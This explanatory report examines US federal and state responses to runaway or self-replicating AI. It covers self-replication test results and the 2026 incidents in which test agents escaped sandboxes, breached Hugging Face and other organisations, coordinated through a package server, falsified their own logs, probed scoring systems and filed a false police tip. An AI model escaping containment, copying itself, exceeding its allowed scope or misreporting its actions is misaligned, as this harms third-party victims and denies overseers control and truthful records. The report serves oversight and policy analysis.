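# Which US agencies would respond to a runaway or self-replicating AI system

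## What a runaway AI incident is and which agencies it involves

A runaway AI system is one that acts outside its operator's instructions and that the operator cannot promptly stop. The operator is whoever runs the system, often the company that built it. Several US bodies would have some part in stopping such a system. The FBI investigates computer intrusions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps organisations defend their networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command have deep technical skill. Private companies own most of the computers on which an escaped system could run. No federal statute appears to put any one of them in charge.

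The systems in question are AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. A language model by itself only produces text, but the tools let an agent run code, use websites or log in to other computers, often for many steps without anyone approving each one.

The most important factor in stopping an agent is who holds its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Whoever has that file and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off that access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot shut down the copies. Self-replication means an AI system copying itself to computers its operator did not assign to it and getting the copy to run there.

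On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that it directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the existing statutory definition of AI and does not change older documents. Office names have also changed. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report uses "AI" except in official names.

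### When the AI is the source

On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The practices are meant to prevent what the agencies call an "SI control incident". According to the National Law Review, the term covers "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to limit the task or maintain human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

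Federal law already defined a cybersecurity incident, and the agencies defined a control incident alongside it. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. If a thief breaks into a laboratory's network and copies a model's weights, that is a cybersecurity incident, because the model has done nothing. An agent under test that disables its monitoring software without anyone's instruction causes a control incident, even though no outsider has attacked anything.

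A control incident can also be a cybersecurity incident. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's server has caused a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the server's owner. The overlap matters because the FBI and CISA already handle intrusions. It is much less clear which agency would handle a control incident with no intrusion. Some of the agencies' own examples are of this kind, such as an agent that moves machinery in unauthorised ways, contacts outsiders, or makes payments nobody approved.

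The Vanguard USA reports that an agent's action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. It also excludes backdoored models, which somebody has deliberately altered to misbehave on a hidden cue. The agencies want to know whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, and in both cases it was following an instruction, though from the wrong person. The distinction makes some sense, since a hijacked agent has a human attacker whom investigators can look for, while an agent that strays by itself points to a fault in the model or the controls around it. NIST is considering a similar split in its main incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes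 one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

Victims may see the exclusion differently. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls it a blind spot. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is fair. A hospital with an agent loose in its network has the same problem regardless of who gave the agent its instructions, and responders may not know on the first day whether anyone did. The federal definition of a control incident also excludes a self-copying agent that someone launches deliberately, however far it spreads, because that person instructed it to spread.

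"Loss of control" is a stronger term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Most control incidents should be far less severe. The operator ends the run, works out what happened and tightens the controls. A runaway system is one whose run the operator has failed to end, at least for the moment.

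### What a self-replicating system would need

To keep running without its operator, a system would need its weights, computers able to run them, electricity, a network connection, and either money to rent the computers or stolen access to them. Gruetzemacher calls such requirements "survival dependencies" and bases his account of containment on cutting them off. His list also includes factories and autonomous robots because it describes a system at global scale. Systems like today's would need only the shorter list, and nearly everything on it is owned by some person or organization.

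The developer is responsible for guarding the model's weights as long as the only copies are on machines it controls. An agent may do a lot of damage while its model runs on those machines, but the developer can stop the agent by shutting down the model. Once a working copy of the weights is elsewhere, the developer can no longer stop the agent this way.

Computing power limits where a self-replicating AI system can run. In the replication tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), each open-weight model ran on one or two data-centre graphics processors. Ordinary office computers do not have these, and the largest closed models presumably need more of them. The plausible hosts are therefore mostly servers in data centres, which a cloud provider or another owner can turn off.

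Renting computers requires an account and a means of payment, which again involves the cloud provider, as well as banks, whose security is the Treasury's concern. If access is stolen, the rightful owners can revoke the passwords and permissions once they know about the theft. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that has access to many connected services, and they listed revoking credentials among the areas needing more work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

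### How capable current systems are

The longest series of measurements comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The Transformer article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gives the figures as under 5% and over 60%.

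That does not mean models could replicate across the internet six times in ten. The AI Security Institute's benchmark, RepliBench, breaks replication into component tasks, which models attempt separately in a sealed environment, where possible with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors. A model that fails the components probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to put them together, and the institute explicitly does not claim otherwise. It judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", in part because they had trouble getting into new computing resources and keeping their access. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. These judgements cover models released up to October 2025, and the field moves quickly.

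The experiment by Air and colleagues, which Palisade Research published in May 2026, tested the whole sequence in one go. The researchers told an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a copy of a model there. A run succeeded only if the copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs, as did the best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B.

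In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave a Qwen3.6-27B agent one prompt and then left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to three more machines, one after another, with each copy attacking the next target. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers then stopped the chain, although the last copy was still able to continue.

The 81% figure does not measure the chance that a model could escape into the wild, because the servers were easy targets, each with a single weakness and no defences. The closed models also had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight Qwen model instead. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate from 33% to about 15%. The higher rates are also imprecise,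 because each is based on only 36 to 48 counted runs. These limitations are less likely to explain the rise between model generations, because every generation from a given company faced the same task. The chain is a single demonstration, but it shows that copying across borders is possible in practice.

All of this concerns capability. The evidence on whether a system would try is thinner and depends on what counts as trying. Air and colleagues cite earlier work in which over half of the tested models attempted to replicate, though not fully spontaneously, since researchers had put them under operational pressure and given them access to a computing cluster. After the agent breakouts of 2026, it is no longer in doubt that AI systems take unsanctioned actions more broadly. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that in August the AI Security Institute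 found 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 test runs, the worst of them an attempt to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute had switched off the models' cyber misuse filters and given them internet access, and the report concerns unsanctioned actions, not self-replication.

### Five cases

Who can act depends heavily on where the system is running and on who, if anyone, controls its model. Most incidents would fall into one of five cases.

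1. The system is still inside the developer's infrastructure. It may be reaching out to other people's computers, but the model runs on machines the developer controls, and the developer can shut it down without anyone's permission. The government's part is mainly to find out, and to help those affected.

2. The system is running on a US cloud, on machines that it or somebody else has rented or broken into. The cloud provider has its hand on the switch, if it can tell which of its many customers' machines to turn off. It is also within reach of US courts.

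3. The system is on victims' machines. These could belong to universities, hospitals or small companies, and some owners will not know that anything is wrong. No single company can disable the copies, and an agency that wants to do so has to enter computers belonging to people who have committed no crime.

4. The system is on foreign servers. A US court order may count for little there, and the choice is between asking another government for help and acting without it.

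5. The system is built on an open-weight model with no controlling developer. Nobody can withdraw the model, and shutting down one copy does not stop anyone from starting another.

The fifth case concerns control of the model and the other four concern its location, so an open-weight agent can also be on a US cloud or a foreign server. One incident can also pass through several cases quickly. The Palisade chain involved an open-weight model on rented machines in four countries and ended in less time than many organisations would need to convene a meeting. Air and colleagues conclude that a self-spreading agent has no single point of containment and that responders must disable every copy.

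### The bodies involved

The White House gave several agencies new AI security work in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the main document, Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security. Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices, lists the tasks in the order and a companion national security memorandum in its guide *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* The listed tasks include testing models, finding and patching software flaws, and protecting government networks, but none is to stop an AI system that has escaped.

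Horizon also warns that the roles change quickly, noting that Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. The federal entries below follow its account and include the reporting channels that the October guidance added.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| FBI | Leads federal investigations of cyber intrusions and enforces computer crime law |
| CISA | Runs cyber defence for most civilian federal agencies and advises operators of critical infrastructure |
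| NSA | Gathers signals intelligence, helps secure classified and military networks, and takes voluntary reports of control incidents |
| Cyber Command | Directs military operations in cyberspace, under a commander who also heads NSA |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and takes voluntary reports of control incidents |
| Treasury | Works to secure the financial sector and leads a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
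| State offices | Receive developers' reports of "critical safety incidents", serious AI events that each state's law defines in its own way |
| Cloud providers | Own and rent out computing power, and can suspend accounts or shut down machines |

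## How the 2026 breakouts were found, reported and handled

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached the open internet and broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents are the only real test so far of how companies and agencies respond when an AI system escapes. The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the October guidance in TechRadar writes that the four companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, but his own count is over 80. The best documented case is the July breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download.

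### Warnings at OpenAI in May and June

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards used in its public products so that it could see the models' full ability. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no open route to the internet. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server, and they got out of the sandbox through that server.

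According to the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, agents began leaving one another notes on the package server in May, and by May 26 they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that a team inside the company noticed this. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

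Responders didn't find out how far the compromise went until the agents' traffic knocked the server out late on July 4. They took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again within about a day.

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, accuses the company of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. The June 27 decision partly supports him, because the responders had seen the message board and let the run continue when the company could have stopped its agents. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the message board meant.

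### Hugging Face catches an unknown attacker

OpenAI dates the start of the July activity to July 8, when its agents regained internet access. On Saturday, July 11, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems, having inferred that the site might hold material relevant to their test. They found users' login credentials exposed on the internet and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get further in. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By July 13, they had run code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and copied four private code repositories.

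Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring system worked. Some also disguised their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained entries showing different commands from the ones the agent had run. The researchers described this as small-scale, but it means that an investigator cannot assume an agent's own log is accurate.

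Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on July 16, explained that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They could tell that the attacker was a swarm of AI agents, but not whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

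The company also had trouble using AI to investigate. Its analysts first tried leading commercial models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would normally take days. Any agency that plans to use AI in its own investigations could have the same problem, and would do better to find out beforehand.

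### OpenAI identifies its own agents

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The alert that led OpenAI to the truth about the breach came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected unusual requests from agents that were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

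During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine outside their container. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began shutting the runs down, an agent solved the test problem.

The next day, responders searched an outside account that the agents had used for storage and found Hugging Face credentials in it. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation of the same incident. Its staff had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in their records. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

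OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the intrusion to work out that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had been free of them for about a week. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on July 20 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It stopped training and running the model on July 25. On July 29 it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which the earlier sweep had missed. The first of the five cases above, in which the system is still on the developer's machines, is legally the easiest, but the developer still took ten days from the first alert to find every running version.

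### What federal agencies are known to have done

No public account gives the date a federal agency first learned of the breach. Hugging Face had reported it to "law enforcement agencies" by July 16, without naming them. It reported an ordinary intrusion by an unknown attacker, but five days later the source turned out to be an OpenAI test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

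Accounts of OpenAI's contacts with the government are just as vague. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An unnamed source in the same article said OpenAI had been in touch with the US government since learning of the breach. In its technical report's account of the initial response, OpenAI lists its lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and the maker of the package server, but no government agency.

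Combs (2026) reported on July 23, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment. Two months later, the FBI had still not publicly announced any investigation into the year's breakouts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* By then, the FBI's director had told Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. None of these accounts describes any action by CISA, NSA or CAISI.

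Despite this silence, the agencies may have acted. The FBI does not usually confirm investigations, and CISA can advise a victim without either of them announcing it. An agency might have been in contact with Hugging Face from the first day. The accounts show that Hugging Face closed the holes and removed the agents, and that OpenAI stopped the test runs. Neither company credits a federal agency with any part of that.

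On September 10, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Chris Van Hollen called on the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information they could use to assess its models. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack in his request. The request suggests that the agencies, at least in his view, did not yet have the information they needed.

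### Other completed intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on July 23. That day it found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all of its hacking tests. By the next day it had identified three break-ins at three organisations, which it notified on July 27. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that the review covered around 141,000 test runs, and that neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had detected the activity when it happened.

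Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes three break-ins, all by agents that were supposed to attack fictional targets. In one, the made-up company shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, it found and broke into the real site. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the public library from which Python programmers download code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The third break-in was by an internal research model that had also failed to reach its intended target.

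While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion in a batch that its first search had missed. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026. Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months before anyone discovered the intrusion.

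Less is public about the other two companies. Meta has said that a "misconfiguration" during testing let a model get onto the internet and hack another company, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Google has made a similar disclosure. A TechRadar article says that Google's Gemini breached three companies in May and that Google took roughly four months to confirm it. Both details rest on that article, so they are best treated as provisional.

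### Probes, web forms and a false tip

Some incidents on the same lists were not break-ins, or have not been shown to be. One again involved Hugging Face. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as May 13 and then sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently looking for weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and others who reviewed the evidence saw no sign that this earlier attempt got into Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May 13 event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what its August report had described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them publicly.

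The TechRadar article also lists government websites, including US State Department forms and the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays out Australia's public health benefits. It says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after "the breach", a figure with no firmer source. The article does not explain whether the agent got past a login or only used pages open to anyone. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites, but probing a site does not necessarily mean getting into it. An agent that reads public data or fills in a public form may be violating its operator's rules without breaking into anything.

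The other delay in the TechRadar article, 72 days before anyone detected a false police tip, has better support. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed to have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved murder. According to the police department's statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

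The police found no sign of unauthorised access, and a spam filter had caught the tip before any investigator saw it. The model was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic also notified the White House. This is the only incident here for which a company has said whom it told in the federal government, although it did far less damage than the break-ins.

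### Who contained each case

The table counts days from the start of each incident. "None named" means the public accounts above name no agency, though one may have taken part.

| Incident (2026) | Date | Who detected it | Days to detection | Days to notifying the victim | Agency involved | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 2 for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | 9, though the victim already knew | Unnamed law enforcement agencies received a report | Hugging Face closed the flaws and revoked credentials |
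| Claude models break into three organisations | Before July 24 | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear (3 days after discovery) | None named | Apparently the end of each test run |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a fourth | January | Anthropic | About 7 months | Unclear | None named | Apparently the end of the test run |
| Meta model hacks a company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None named | Unclear |
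| Gemini breaches three companies | May, per TechRadar | Unclear | About 4 months to confirm, per TechRadar | Unclear | None named | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face (no breach of its systems shown) | From May 13 | Outside researcher | Over 3 months | Unclear | None named | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare portal (extent unclear) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 84, per TechRadar | Services Australia, as the affected party | Unclear |
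| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip (no intrusion) | July 18 | Anthropic | 72 | 81 | Philadelphia police, as the recipient; White House notified | Spam filter |

No federal agency is known to have contained any of these incidents. Most were over before anyone knew about them. Neither Anthropic nor the victims noticed the first three break-ins, so those probably stopped because the tests finished. Even an agency with unlimited legal powers would have made no difference in those cases, because nobody could have told it about them.

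Late discovery also makes investigation harder. TechRadar notes that many organisations keep their security logs for only 90 days, so the victim of the January intrusion may have deleted the relevant records months before Anthropic found the case. If so, the developer's transcripts would be the main evidence of what its own agent did, and METR found that such transcripts can be wrong in places.

None of these incidents is known to have involved lasting self-replication. Hugging Face described the attackers' control system as "self-migrating", but only the channel through which the agents sent commands moved between public services. The agents also left small control programs on Hugging Face's machines, but the models behind them ran in OpenAI's test environment, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. The 2026 breakouts have therefore tested only the first of the five cases, in which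 a developer can still shut the model down.

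## How an incident report reaches federal responders

No federal law specifically requires AI developers to report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that do, but the reports go to state offices, and only California's law was in force during the 2026 breakouts. Developers can report to federal agencies voluntarily, and a general federal rule on cyber incidents that might cover some breakouts is waiting for White House approval.

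### What California requires developers to report

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. It applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must report any "critical safety incident". The statute's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has four limbs, and an event that meets any one of them qualifies:

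1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

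A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

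A self-replicating system would fit the last description, but replication alone is not reportable. If a frontier model copied its weights to a server abroad, the first and third criteria would not apply until someone was hurt. The fourth could apply earlier, but it requires deception, and a model that copied itself over an open connection without hiding anything might not meet it.

The law also does not require reports of incidents involving smaller models, though it encourages frontier developers to submit them. The Qwen model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's demonstration has 27 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a model of that size would need over 600 trillion tokens to reach the law's threshold, far more than developers are known to use.

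### Deadlines, confidentiality and federal substitutes

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), under the reporting section of the law, also on Counsel Stack. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal that the public can also use, so a victim or an outside researcher could file a report.

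If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This is the law's only deadline under which a report could go directly to a federal body such as the FBI, but the developer chooses the recipient, and a city police department might qualify.

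The 24-hour rule also applies only to a *critical safety incident* that poses an imminent risk, so the event must already have met one of the four criteria for such an incident. Suppose an agent is loose in a hospital's network but has neither injured anyone nor deceived its developer. Read literally, the law sets no deadline for reporting it, however likely it is that a patient will die. That fits poorly with the purpose described in a California State Assembly committee's analysis, which was to have severe or high-risk events "tracked and addressed in a timely manner".

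Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the state attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

A federal reporting scheme could eventually take the place of California's. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard then meets California's reporting requirements by doing so, and violates state law if it breaks that standard. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that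 opts in. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA would qualify only if their reporting standards were at least about as strict as California's.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses the same four-part definition as California's law, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) shows. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (formerly SB 315) does too. The main difference is the reporting deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Illinois also chose 72 hours, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its law takes effect on the same day as New York's.

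| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from having facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
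| Receiving office | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, plus the attorney general |
| Forwarding to federal agencies | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Public records | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Federal scheme can stand in | Yes | Yes, but the state gets copies | Yes, if the scheme also requires independent audits |
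| First annual summary due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

New York gives its officials somewhat better guidance on when to forward a report. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) suggests that they consider how severe the incident is, whether the risk is continuing and whether agencies need to coordinate. The office can also forward the summaries that large developers file, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. California and Illinois collect such summaries too, but their forwarding clauses do not mention them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find such restrictions confusing because the information most relevant to national security is likely to come from internal use.

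New York's office can add to the reporting duties by rule. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) mentions information gathered after a critical safety incident. An earlier Illinois General Assembly text of the bill set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report and $3 million for later ones.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

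The July breach of Hugging Face is a good test of the four limbs, which all three states share.

The agents stole credentials and copied private code, but there is no public account of them taking a frontier model's weights. Even if they had, the breach would not meet the condition on access to model weights, because it caused no known death or injury.

The agents' conduct fits the catastrophic harm category because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and had evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

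SB 53 does not define "loss of control." OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents until it began stopping the test runs on July 19, but no one died or was injured.

Deception is the only category that could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might have met some of its conditions, but found it much less clear that it met all of them. They noted that public reporting did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside researchers' report in August gave some evidence that they had, because some transcripts showed different commands from the ones the agents had run. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were not doing this to get around its monitoring.

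The agents were in an OpenAI evaluation at the time, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer's controls. This one was designed to measure hacking ability, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, which overstates the exclusion.

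The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach did limited financial harm. But the condition is about risk, so the small amount of damage does not settle whether it was met. About 700 agents joining an attack that nobody ordered is at least some evidence of greater risk. A developer could have justified reporting the breach under this condition, but also had a respectable argument for not reporting it.

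California decided that the breach did not qualify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026), 16 days before the outside researchers published their evidence of disguised commands. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. According to the article, the law also did not cover the Anthropic and Meta break-ins or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

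OpenAI could still have filed a report. No public record shows a developer reporting an incident under SB 53, or Cal OES forwarding one to a federal agency, but the reports are confidential, so both could have happened. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Cal OES must send the legislature its first annual summary by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, but it may show whether any reports were filed.

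Even if the breach had counted as a reportable incident, a report might have come too late to help remove the agents. OpenAI confirmed its agents' role on July 20, so California's deadline would have fallen on August 4 and a 72-hour deadline on July 23. Hugging Face had removed the agents about a week before OpenAI linked them to the breach.

A report on the earlier warning, the June 27 alert that exposed the agents' message board, would have been far more useful. A 72-hour deadline counted from that alert would have fallen on June 30, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, in the middle of the break-in. But the New York and Illinois deadlines run from when a developer has reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. OpenAI says its leaders did not yet understand the warning, so those deadlines may not have started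 on June 27.

### Reporting directly to CISA

Any organisation can report a cyber incident through CISA's online portal. Federal civilian agencies must report their incidents, but reporting is voluntary for most private companies. MeriTalk (2026) reports that on November 9 CISA introduced a more detailed form, with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or insider threats. The form uses a standard vocabulary for attack methods so that CISA can spot links between incidents that look unrelated. This could help responders recognise an attack by a swarm of AI agents, because each victim might see only a small part of it.

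The form suits a victim better than a developer. Responders most need a developer to tell them which model is involved, where it is running and whether the developer can still shut it down, none of which is an attack method. The October practices partly fill the gap. The National Law Review explains that developers should first meet any legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and NSA about the control incident, including why the agent acted as it did.

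Some reports to CISA may soon become mandatory. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. These duties start only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and sent the final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk. Its final terms are not public.

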